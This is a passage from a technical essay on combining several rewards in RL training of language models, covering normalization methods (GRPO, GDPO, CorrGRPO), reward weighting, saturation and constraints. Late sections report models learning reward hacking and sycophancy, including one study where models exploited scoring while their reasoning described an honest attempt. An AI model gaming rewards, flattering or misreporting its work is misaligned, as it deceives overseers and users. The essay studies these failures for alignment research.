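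Normalizing each reward separately makes a criterion's influence depend on how hard it is to meet. For a pass-or-fail reward that a share p of the rollouts pass, the normalized score of a passing rollout is √((1 − p)/p). If three in four rollouts have the right format but only one in four has the right answer, the right format scores 0.58 and a right answer scores 1.73, or three times as much. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the single-reward version of this effect as an adaptive step size, because the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward shrinks as a prompt becomes very easy or very hard, and dividing by it enlarges the update.

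When every rollout for a prompt passes, the reward stops affecting training on that prompt. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) proposes adjusting each reward's weight according to how saturated it is, and treats GDPO as the special case without this adjustment. The paper also shows that when there is only one reward and only M of the B prompts in a batch still have rollouts with different scores, normalizing across the batch increases those prompts' advantages by a factor of √(B/M). With 16 such prompts in a batch of 64, the advantages double. These few prompts can therefore have a large influence late in training.

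### A test on tool calling

Liu and colleagues tested their method by training small models to call software tools. One reward scored the structure of the output as 0 or 1. The other compared the model's tool calls with the correct ones and ranged from −3 to 3. The rewards had equal weights, but the second's range was six times as wide. The training set had 4,000 examples, and each run lasted 100 steps with four rollouts per question. The results below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public test of tool use, averaged over five runs per training method.

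| Training method | Correct format | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.74% | 17.88% |
| GRPO | 76.33% | 30.18% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0% | 29.26% |
| GDPO | 80.66% | 32.81% |

GDPO's advantage over GRPO is modest. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the gap in correct-format rate shrank to 0.6 points (82.23% for GDPO and 81.64% for GRPO). In the paper's mathematics experiments on larger models, GRPO was slightly more accurate on several benchmarks, so the summary claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is too strong.

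Dropping the standard deviation preserves the difference between (0, 1) and (0, 2), which then produce advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. But the model failed to learn the format in all five runs, scoring 0%. Its accuracy was only a point below GRPO's, so a developer watching accuracy alone could have missed the failure.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The scales of the rewards suggest a more specific explanation, although the paper doesn't test it. If half the rollouts on a prompt score −3 for correctness and half score 3, with no difference in format, their rewards deviate from the mean by ±3. If the rollouts on another prompt differ only in format, the deviations are ±0.5. GRPO rescales both to ±1, so the format prompt counts as much as the correctness prompt. Without the rescaling, the correctness prompt counts six times as much, and the format reward may have been too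 weak to learn from in 100 steps.

### What the remedies cost

The same rescaling can do harm when a reward is noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each score as the response's true quality plus random error. When several responses are about equally good, most of the variation in their scores is error, and dividing by the standard deviation puts that error on the same scale as real differences in quality. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary chat prompts with a learned reward model, which gives dense, noisy scores. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little difference on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward.

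This ablation normalized a single reward, so it doesn't directly test GDPO, but normalizing each reward separately should make the problem worse. Suppose that half the rollouts for a prompt pass the tests, so the test scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, while a preference model gives all the rollouts nearly the same score, with a standard deviation of 0.01, all of it noise. If the algorithm adds the scores before normalizing, the noise has an effective weight of 0.02 relative to the tests and does no damage, but if it normalizes them separately, the noise counts as much as the tests.

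One way around this is to fix each reward's scale in advance, using its mean and standard deviation over a whole dataset. Ichihara and colleagues tried this on their translation task, and it also prevented the model from exploiting the readability reward. They conclude that a reasonable scale is what matters, and that normalizing within each group is only one way to get it. A fixed scale would keep tiny reward differences small on prompts where the responses are equally good. However, they found that the mean and standard deviation differ between datasets, which can destabilize training when the prompts change. Li and colleagues avoid the question of scale by multiplying their quality and diversity rewards instead of adding them.

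Equalizing rewards is also a mistake if the developer meant them to be unequal. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) rejects separate normalization because it would erase the relative scale of the components, and instead divides them all by one common factor. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style, or when one reward model is less reliable than another. In one of their tests, a preference model that favors long answers competed with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised a Llama model's preference score from 5.26 to 5.56, but the length score fell from 0.42 to 0.37. With separate normalization, the scores were almost unchanged, ending at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for two conflicting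 goals, though a developer who wanted training to improve the answers might disagree.

CorrGRPO, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, leaves the sum of rewards alone and changes only what GRPO divides by:

advantage = (R − group mean of R) / √(sum of the correlations of all pairs of rewards)

Correlations don't depend on scale, so a reward can't dominate this denominator just by having large values. In the three-reward example, the denominator falls from 3.94 to 2.32, and every advantage in the group grows by about 70%. The effective weights keep the same proportions, so the third reward is still nine times as influential as each of the others. Hu and colleagues show that, for any one prompt, the reward-driven part of the update points in the same direction as under GRPO. Their method changes how much that prompt counts relative to others in the batch.

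They report better coding results with CorrGRPO than with GDPO. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model solved an average of 51.5% of problems across four benchmarks after CorrGRPO, compared with 48.9% after GDPO and 47.3% after GRPO. Most of the gain over GDPO came from the benchmark whose training problems they used, where CorrGRPO solved 24.1% of 228 test problems and GDPO solved 16.2%. But a smaller share of that model's programs ran without errors (80.7%, compared with 84.2% for GDPO), and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, than it had before any training. Adding the new denominator to GDPO lowered its average from 48.9% to 48.2%.

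The reason CorrGRPO helps is also unclear. Its denominator ignores scale, so prompts on which the rewards vary widely count for more than they would under GRPO. Removing the standard deviation from GRPO has much the same effect, but Hu and colleagues' main experiments don't include that simpler variant. They therefore can't separate the benefit of using correlations from the benefit of no longer dividing by the standard deviation.

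These results don't settle which method a frontier developer should use. The models compared had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones, and the people who proposed each method also ran the tests that favored it. Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2's training used GRPO without the standard deviation, the same variant that failed to teach the format in their tool-calling test. Since DeepSeek trained a full-size model that way, the failure probably depends on the particular rewards and training setup.

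## Predicting behavior from a change in reward weights

Suppose a model's answers are too short, so a developer halves the weight on the length reward. If the training algorithm normalizes each reward separately, the length reward now has half its former influence relative to the others. The developer still can't predict from this whether the answers will get longer, or by how much.

### A sweep that barely moved the model

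Liu and colleagues tried such cuts on DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model. They trained it for 500 steps on competition mathematics with two pass-or-fail rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and set the length weight to 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 in separate runs. They ran the sweep with both GRPO and GDPO, first with this plain length reward and then with a conditioned version described below. Each cell gives accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest, followed by the share of answers over the limit. Before training, these figures were 55.4% and 85.6%.

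| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

With the plain reward, halving the length weight raised the share of overlong answers by only 0.2 percentage points under GRPO and 0.6 under GDPO. The cut from 0.75 to 0.5 lowered the share slightly under both methods. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and more than 95% of answers still met the limit. Some of these differences amount to very few answers. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of the contest's 30 problems, so 0.2 points is about one of the 480 answers.

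Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns the easier reward first, almost regardless of its weight. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with equal weights, it reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness score dropped. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to decline after about 400 steps.

A rough calculation, which the paper doesn't make, shows why the cuts to the length weight had so little effect. With equal weights, GRPO raised the share of AIME answers within the limit from 14.4% to 97.9%, which adds 0.835 to the average length reward. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points, which subtracts 0.052 from the average accuracy reward. At a length weight of 0.25, the gain is still worth 0.21, four times the loss. On these figures, shorter answers raise the total reward unless the length weight falls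 below about 0.06. This calculation uses test scores in place of training rewards and ignores that brevity reduces accuracy more on some problems than others. To forecast the effect of a weight change, a developer would need to know how much accuracy the model loses by being brief, which is hard to know before training.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

Liu and colleagues also tried changing what the length reward measures instead of lowering its weight. With equal weights, the plain version gives a short wrong answer a total of 1, the same as a long correct one. The conditioned version gives the length reward only if the answer is also correct, so a short wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one earns 1, and a short correct one earns 2. A gate of this kind would have prevented the trade between warmth and accuracy in the GLM-5 example.

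At equal weights under GDPO, conditioning raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its level before training. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, accuracy rose by 3.1 points and the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

Conditioning also made the direction of the weights' effect predictable, but not its size. Each cut in the weight now produced more overlong answers under both methods. Under GRPO the increases were fairly even, but under GDPO the share of overlong answers rose from 12.3% to 31.9% with the first cut and by less than a point over the next two combined. A straight line through the first two GDPO settings would have predicted about 71% at a weight of 0.25, but the actual figure was 32.8%.

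Adding a new reward is also a weight change, from zero to a positive number, and it can affect behavior that the new reward doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to write code with two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and a conditioned length reward. They then added a third reward for programs that run without errors. Under GRPO, the share of programs with errors on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, fell from 14.1% to 3.9%, as intended. The share of overlong responses also changed, and the direction depended on the problem set. It rose from 14.2% to 19.3% on CodeContests and from 5.2% to 11.2% on APPS, but fell from 18.1% to 16.9% on Codeforces.

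### Fixed weights, changing mixture

Once every rollout for a prompt gets the full score on a reward, that reward is saturated for that prompt and no longer affects the update. As this happens on more prompts, the remaining rewards determine more of each update, so the effective mixture of rewards changes even if the developer keeps the reward weights fixed.

To predict how the mixture will change, a developer has to know which reward the model will learn first, which isn't always obvious. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, trained models on Liu and colleagues' tool-calling task. Correctness leveled off at around steps 25 to 30, while format, which might seem easier to learn, stayed near zero for most of that time and rose only afterwards. Correctness may have come first because its reward had a wider range. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of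 MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, describe the opposite order, with the format reward saturating early in models that learned to identify things like aircraft and flowers in photographs.

A reward that is nearly saturated can still have a strong effect on some prompts. If 15 of 16 rollouts meet the length limit, normalizing each reward separately gives those 15 a length score of 0.26 each and the other one −3.87. This strongly discourages rare violations, which is useful unless the low score is a grader's mistake. He et al. argue that the remaining variation in a well-learned reward is mostly noise of this kind, and that it interferes with rewards the model is still learning.

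Their remedy recalculates the weights for each batch:

weight of a reward = its coefficient of variation / sum of all the rewards' coefficients of variation

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a pass-or-fail reward, it equals √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of rollouts that pass. If 90% of rollouts pass one reward and 10% pass another, the coefficients are 0.33 and 3, so the first reward gets 10% of the weight and the second gets 90%.

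In the tool-calling test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format noticeably sooner with this rule than with plain GRPO. The rule raised final accuracy only slightly, from 32.6% to 33.5% when added to GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% when added to GDPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.1 and 1.0 points, respectively. He and colleagues averaged each result over four evaluations of the same trained model, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

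*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* measures saturation differently, by how close a reward's average is to its maximum. If s is the average as a fraction of the reward's range, the method multiplies the nominal weight by (1 − s)^γ, where the exponent γ sets the strength of the adjustment. For example, if the length reward averages 0.96, correctness averages 0.40 and γ = 1, the multipliers are 0.04 and 0.60, so correctness counts 15 times as much as before relative to length. With nominal weights of 1, a short wrong answer with normalized scores of +1.0 for length and −0.5 for correctness has a total of +0.5, and training reinforces it. The adjustment changes the total to 0.04 − 0.30 = −0.26, so training discourages the answer instead.

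The paper compares this method with GDPO on 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, using five mathematics benchmarks and three combinations of model and rewards. With one training run per configuration, the method had higher accuracy in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It also produced a larger share of overlong answers in 10 of the 15, though never more than 1.7%. In a separate test with repeated runs of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the method averaged 49.9% accuracy and 856 tokens per answer, compared with 47.4% and 855 tokens for He and colleagues' rule and 42.6% and 487 tokens for GDPO. The lead over He and colleagues' rule is about the size of the variation between training runs, and much of the lead over GDPO may come from allowing longer answers.

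Neither rule makes behavior easy to forecast. The mixture now depends on how quickly the model learns each reward, and the exponent γ is another setting whose effect the developer has to find out. The saturation formula also gives a reward more weight when its average is low, even if the model can't raise that average. If a faulty grader rejects 30% of good answers, its reward can never average much above 0.7, so that reward keeps a large share of the weight however good the model gets.

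### Trade-offs that no weighted sum selects

Sometimes no choice of weights gives the developer the behavior they want. Suppose that training could produce three code reviewers with these average scores:

| Reviewer | Thoroughness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Terse | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The developer wants the balanced reviewer. With a weight of w on thoroughness and 1 − w on brevity, the exhaustive reviewer totals w, the terse one totals 1 − w, and the balanced one totals 0.45 at any weight. Since either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, the balanced reviewer never has the highest total, even though neither of the others beats it on both scores. The outcome also changes abruptly, from the terse reviewer at w = 0.49 to the exhaustive one at w = 0.51.

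A reviewer that chose at random between exhaustive and terse reviews would average 0.50 on both scores, which is higher than the balanced reviewer scores. Adding it would not help, though, because no user would receive a balanced review.

The KL penalty weakens this result but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the three rows are instead three possible responses to one prompt, equally likely under the reference model, and β is 0.1. The ideal policy from the first section is most likely to give the balanced response when the weights are equal, and it then does so 23% of the time.

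A rule other than a weighted sum can favor the balanced reviewer. If the total is the lower of the two scores, the balanced reviewer gets 0.45 and the others get 0. Multiplying the scores also favors the balanced reviewer. The conditioned length reward isn't a weighted sum either, since it multiplies the length score by the correctness score before adding the result.

### Forecasting before the full run

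Several methods can estimate the effect of new weights with less compute than a full training run. One is to check in advance whether two rewards conflict or are aligned, meaning that a model can improve on both. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) tested two such checks. The first is the conflict rate, which is how often the two objectives favor different responses in the training data. The second is the correlation between the two objectives' scores on responses that the model writes before the training run.

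They then trained 7-billion-parameter models at several weights, always pairing helpfulness with a second objective. The models learned from pairs of better and worse responses, without reinforcement learning. The data came from HelpSteer, which people scored, and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored.

| Second objective | Data | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
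| Correctness | HelpSteer | 0.98 | 2.7% | All |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 0.91 | 6.7% | All |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 0.10 | 20.2% | Two of five |
| Longer answers | HelpSteer | −0.16 | 22.6% | One |
| Shorter answers | HelpSteer | 0.16 | 77.4% | None |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 0.85 | 18.1% | None |
| Instruction-following | UltraFeedback | 0.88 | 16.4% | None |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 0.81 | 19.2% | None |

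The checks worked well on HelpSteer. On UltraFeedback, every model got worse on the second objective, even though the high correlations suggested that both objectives would improve together. Of the five pairs with a correlation above 0.8, only two improved together.

In hindsight, a conflict rate below 10% identifies exactly the two pairs that improved at every weight. But the apparent conflict on UltraFeedback may not be real. Some of those models wrote nearly 1,000 words on average, and more than 95% of their responses repeated a sequence of four words. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new responses from the same models with repetition suppressed, scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15, which fits the correlations much better. They caution that the same reward model scored both sets of responses, so the increase might partly reflect a tendency to score repetitive text lower.

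Another way to forecast the effect of new weights is a method called rewarded soups, in which developers train one model per reward and average the models' parameters in proportion to the weights they are considering. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that this avoids the new training run that a weighted sum of rewards needs for every set of weights. But the averaged model has not been optimized for the weights it represents. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that if the individual models differ greatly, the average can perform poorly on every objective.

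Averaging should work better between models trained at similar reward weights, and Tsoi and Dönmez measured how well. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to balance helpfulness against harmlessness at weights 0.2 apart, averaged neighboring pairs, and compared each average with a model trained directly at the midpoint. The averaged models' mean error was 1.11 points on the helpfulness scale and 1.18 on the harmlessness scale. Using the nearest existing model instead gave errors of 1.06 and 2.32. In five of the ten comparisons, they detected no difference between the averaged model and the directly trained model. But at a weight of 0.9, the averaged model was far off on helpfulness. Each model came from a single training run, so some of these errors may be ordinary variation between runs.

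A developer can also try the new weights on a smaller model, as DeepSeek did to test R1's language reward. Results from He and colleagues suggest some caution, because GDPO beat GRPO by 1.3 points on their 1.5-billion-parameter model but lost by 0.7 points on the 3-billion one. Gaps this small could be noise, in which case such a trial couldn't have settled the choice between the two methods.

Shortening the trial is also risky because models learn different rewards at different times. If a tool-calling run stopped at step 25, the model would appear unable to learn the format. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, a trial that ended at step 100 would have shown the early drop in correctness but not the recovery under GDPO or the later decline under GRPO.

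All of these methods forecast scores, so they are little help in predicting behavior that no one is scoring. Tsoi and Dönmez's checks did not predict the repetition; they found it because they also measured length and repeated phrases. Zhu and colleagues were similarly surprised when they trained a 2-billion-parameter model to classify images, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The model's written reasoning became shorter, although no reward measured its length.

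Accuracy measured before training partly predicted that training would shorten the model's reasoning. Zhu and colleagues found that direct answers were more accurate than answers that followed written reasoning on three of the four image sets, which suggests that a reward for accuracy would favor less reasoning. On the fourth, which covered pet breeds, reasoning raised accuracy from 56.4% to 66.4%, but training shortened the reasoning there too.

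## Rewards that restrain behaviors they were not designed for

A reward can restrain a behavior it was not designed to measure. Suppose a rubric for code reviews gives credit for naming defects, and the grader marks down any review that calls a buggy program excellent. The rubric discourages flattery even though its designers were thinking only about bugs. OpenAI has said that its primary reward had been holding sycophancy in check before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A developer who doesn't know about this second effect can easily weaken it by accident.

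### Two safe changes that fail together

The first section worked out the net incentive for praise from two code reviews that were otherwise identical. The general formula is

net incentive = w₁Δr₁ + w₂Δr₂ + … + wₙΔrₙ

Here Δr is a component's score for the response with the behavior minus its score for the response without it, and w is the component's weight. If the sum is positive, training favors the behavior. (If the algorithm normalizes each reward separately, the differences have to be taken after normalization, which can change the sign.)

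In an example with invented numbers, a primary reward scores flattering responses 0.20 lower than matched plain ones, and no other component distinguishes between them. The developer is considering two changes. Change A adds a user signal that favors flattery by 0.15, which alone would leave a net incentive to flatter of −0.05. Change B halves the primary reward's weight, which alone would leave −0.10. With both changes, the net incentive would be 0.15 − 0.10 = +0.05.

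The KL penalty determines how much these differences matter. Under the ideal policy from the first section, the constant Z cancels when one response's probability is divided by the other's, which leaves

odds of flattery after training = odds before training × exp(net incentive / β)

The table uses a β of 0.05 and a starting model that flatters 10% of the time.

| Blend | Net incentive | Odds multiplied by | Flattery after training |
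|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.20 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| Change A | −0.05 | 0.37 | 3.9% |
| Change B | −0.10 | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| Both changes | +0.05 | 2.7 | 23% |

A developer who tests changes A and B separately finds that with either one the model still flatters less than it did before reinforcement learning, and approves both. With both changes in place, the model flatters more than twice as often as it did before reinforcement learning. The changes' effects on the net incentive add up (0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25), so a search for a hidden interaction between the two components would find nothing, even though A alone raises the flattery rate by 3.7 percentage points, B alone by 1.3, and the two together by 23.

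Addition of this kind spoiled a real training run described in *RLNVR* (2025), a paper on learning from unverified real-world rewards. The developers had given the model separate penalties for echoing text, lack of diversity, repetition, certain patterns and empty responses, each worth between 0.1 and 0.3. The positive rewards were typically between 0.1 and 0.8, so several penalties at once could outweigh them. The model learned that the safest response was to echo simple text, although one of the penalties was specifically for echoing. Cutting the penalties by 60% to 75% restored the balance. (The paper gives the largest combined penalty before this fix as 0.85 in one place and 2.8 in another.)

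The table assumes that flattery changes the reward by the same amount in every response, which may not hold for real rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that when the amount varies, the odds of flattery are multiplied by the average of exp(reward/β) over flattering responses, divided by the same average over the rest. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) A few high-scoring responses can dominate such an average. Suppose that all plain responses score the same, while 90% of flattering ones score 0.10 lower and 10% score 0.20 higher. Flattery then lowers the reward by 0.07 on average, but with a β of 0.05 its odds rise by a factor of about 5.6.

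The direction of the effect can also differ between prompts. Shapira and colleagues collected factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, agreement scored higher on average. They then sampled many responses to each prompt from a model and kept the highest-scoring one. On prompts where agreement had scored higher, sycophancy rose as they sampled more responses, and on the others it fell. A general-purpose reward model can therefore restrain sycophancy on most prompts but encourage it on a large minority, which an average over all prompts would hide.

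### How a restraint disappears unnoticed

A reward that restrains a behavior well can appear to have no effect on it. If the primary reward has already made flattery very rare, almost no rollouts contain it, and that part of the reward is saturated. A developer looking for components to simplify would see no sign that this one affects flattery, and may remove it before another reward makes flattering rollouts more common and the restraint matters again. Adding unrelated rewards can also dilute the restraint, which weakens it relative to the KL penalty and lets more of the starting model's habits return.

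Replacing a grader with a better one is risky for a similar reason. *JustRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics for more than 3,000 steps and reached 55% on AIME 2024. With a penalty for overlong answers, the model leveled off at 50%. With both that penalty and a more lenient verifier, which accepts correct answers that a strict one would reject, it leveled off at 45%. The paper suggests that having to format answers precisely pushed the model toward more robust reasoning, and that the lenient verifier removed this incentive. This is a conjecture, and the paper's two ablations didn't test the lenient verifier without the length penalty, so the further drop might depend on the penalty as well.

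New preference data can remove a restraint even if the reward model's design stays the same. Reward models commonly learn from comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference in score between two responses equals the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. Shapira and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, the average of these log-odds determines whether the reward favors agreement or correction. A few lopsided comparisons can therefore outweigh many close ones. In an invented set of ten comparisons, 60% of raters prefer the agreeable response in nine, and only 1% do in the tenth, where the agreeable response is dangerously wrong. The average is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so the reward favors correction. If the next version of the dataset omits the tenth comparison, the average becomes +0.41 and the reward favors agreement, although the raters' opinions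 haven't changed.

A learned restraint can also weaken during a run without any change to the reward model. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, compared responses that a policy wrote during reinforcement learning with the starting model's responses to the same prompts, using a stronger "gold" model to judge which was better. The reward model agreed with the gold model 75.91% of the time on responses that resembled its training data, but only 58.10% of the time on those that didn't, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of unfamiliar responses grew during training. A reward model that penalizes ordinary flattery might therefore miss a new form of it that the policy discovers late in the run.

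The KL penalty can also weaken if developers keep replacing the reference model, as DeepSeek did for R1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of training with such resets should lead to the same ideal policy as one round with the penalty reduced from β to β/k. In the example with both changes, five rounds would reduce the effective β from 0.05 to 0.01 and raise flattery from 23% to 94%. This assumes that every round reaches its ideal policy, which doesn't happen in real training. In the paper's experiments, resets still produced better results on the true reward than a single round.

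### Ablations that released other behaviors

Ablations are more informative here when removing a component changes a behavior it wasn't meant to control. If the component is a penalty that targets a behavior, that behavior can be expected to return without it. For example, *ATLAS* (2026) trained a visual reasoning model to use special "functional" tokens and penalized it for producing too many. Because using the tokens was rewarded, the model produced up to 18.7 of them per response without the penalty, and its average accuracy on the BLINK benchmark fell from 51.3% to 47.0%.

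*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives an example from tool use. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 350 steps with five reward components, then repeated the training with each component set to zero in turn. One component scored the arguments that the model passed to its tools. Without it, the model's score fell by 4.2 points on τ²-bench but rose on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard. The researchers attribute the rise to the model making tool calls more aggressively. The argument reward apparently limited how readily the model called tools, even though a separate efficiency reward set a target number of calls for each task.

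*Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) trains a model to follow harmless instructions and reject harmful ones when they appear in outside data, such as a document it has been asked to read. The training uses four reward signals. Predictably, the model refused too much without the reward for following harmless instructions and complied too much without the reward for rejecting harmful ones. Removing a third signal, which scored the structure of the output, had an unexpected effect. The model's usefulness collapsed, but it still rejected harmful instructions almost as well as before, so a safety test alone would have missed the problem.

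The KL penalty can also have unintended effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. Some of them then misbehaved on unrelated tests. This misalignment was more common without a KL penalty, so the penalty seems to have restrained a behavior it doesn't measure. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the misalignment was neither high nor consistent across all the tests. Models trained with the penalty still learned to exploit the scoring, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the task, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the models safer than they were.

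Other experiments suggest that the KL penalty does not reliably replace a missing restraint. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own confidence, and a KL coefficient of 0.005 moderately reduced the resulting collapse. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a language-model judge, both without a KL penalty and with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every setting.

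One reason may be that the penalty's pull becomes weaker when a behavior is nearly universal or nearly extinct. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this for a model that can either answer a question or abstain. If the model answers with probability p, the pull back toward the starting model is

p(1 − p) × (current log-odds of answering − starting log-odds)

If the starting model answers 95% of the time and the trained one 50%, the pull has a size of 0.25 × 2.94, or about 0.74. If the trained model answers only 1% of the time, it is 0.0099 × 7.54, or about 0.07. The model has moved much further from where it started, but the pull is only about a tenth as strong. The reward's effect shrinks by the same factor of p(1 − p), so correcting the reward at that point may not bring the old behavior back quickly. The same formula would apply to flattery that had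 become nearly universal.

### Turning restraints into constraints

A developer can set explicit limits and let training adjust the weights to meet them, instead of relying on a fixed weight to have the right side effects. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, which they describe as the first study of overoptimization in composite rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the words match a reference reply. The other used a classifier to check whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information.

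"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" first trains models on either the METEOR reward or the intent reward alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases, a separate evaluation score rose and then fell as the reward increased. The paper calls the turning point a proxy point. It then fits a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards together. The surface peaked at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differs from the proxy points found separately. A developer who finds a safe level for each reward in isolation may therefore choose the wrong levels for the two combined.

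The evaluation score was an average of automatic measures of word overlap and diversity, not human ratings. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these measures so that pushing either reward too far would lower the score, so the turning points exist partly by design. The more informative result is that training with the joint thresholds worked better than with the separate ones.

Their best method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to equal its threshold. During training, the weight on a reward (called a Lagrange multiplier) rises while the score is below the threshold and falls while it is above. If the weight becomes negative, training pushes the score back down. Over five runs, this method gave better evaluation scores than the best fixed weights from ten trials. It was also more stable when training ran three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher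 or lower gave worse results. A variant that maximized the weighted rewards while capping each one also performed worse, and its weights could swing widely during training.

The same approach can make an accidental restraint explicit. Suppose the developer in the invented example adds a flattery detector and requires a flattery rate of at most 2%. Under the original blend the rate is 0.2%, so the detector's weight stays at zero. After change A, holding the rate to 2% requires a penalty of about 0.035 per flattering response, and with both changes it requires about 0.135. The weight adjusts without anyone needing to predict how the changes will combine, and the developer can tell from its rise that the rest of the blend has become more favorable to flattery.

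Shapira and colleagues derive a closely related penalty, the smallest one that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. They warn that agreement is often implicit, and that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) also address the unstable weights in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. In their setup, the model maximizes a weighted sum of some rewards while keeping others above set minimums. They point out that common algorithms guarantee only that the average over all training steps approaches a solution, while the developer releases the model from the last step, when the policy and weights may still be oscillating. Their method predicts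 the next change in both and corrects for it. They prove that it converges to the optimal solution in an idealized setting and close to it for real networks, under certain assumptions. The minimums still apply to averages over prompts, so a model could meet a 2% limit on flattery by flattering 20% of the time on a tenth of prompts and never on the rest.

A constraint also applies only to what a developer has thought to measure. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by adding penalties as new unwanted patterns appear during training. Its list of penalties tends to grow because some patterns persist. The paper also found that when a model was trained for creative writing with the reward model alone, the share of reasoning traces that named the source of the prompts, a Reddit forum, grew from 1% to 59%. A constraint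 on the final stories would not have detected this pattern because it appeared in the model's reasoning, which most reward models do not evaluate.

### Was it the reward or the starting model?

Flattery may be rare because the model learned to avoid it from supervised fine-tuning examples before reinforcement learning began, not because a reward restrains it. Shapira and colleagues' analysis supports this possibility, since the change in a behavior's frequency is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its frequency in the starting model. If the starting model almost never flatters, a small reward for flattery has little effect. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that a KL penalty keeps reward hacking rare only if hacking was rare in the reference model and the policy stays close to that model.

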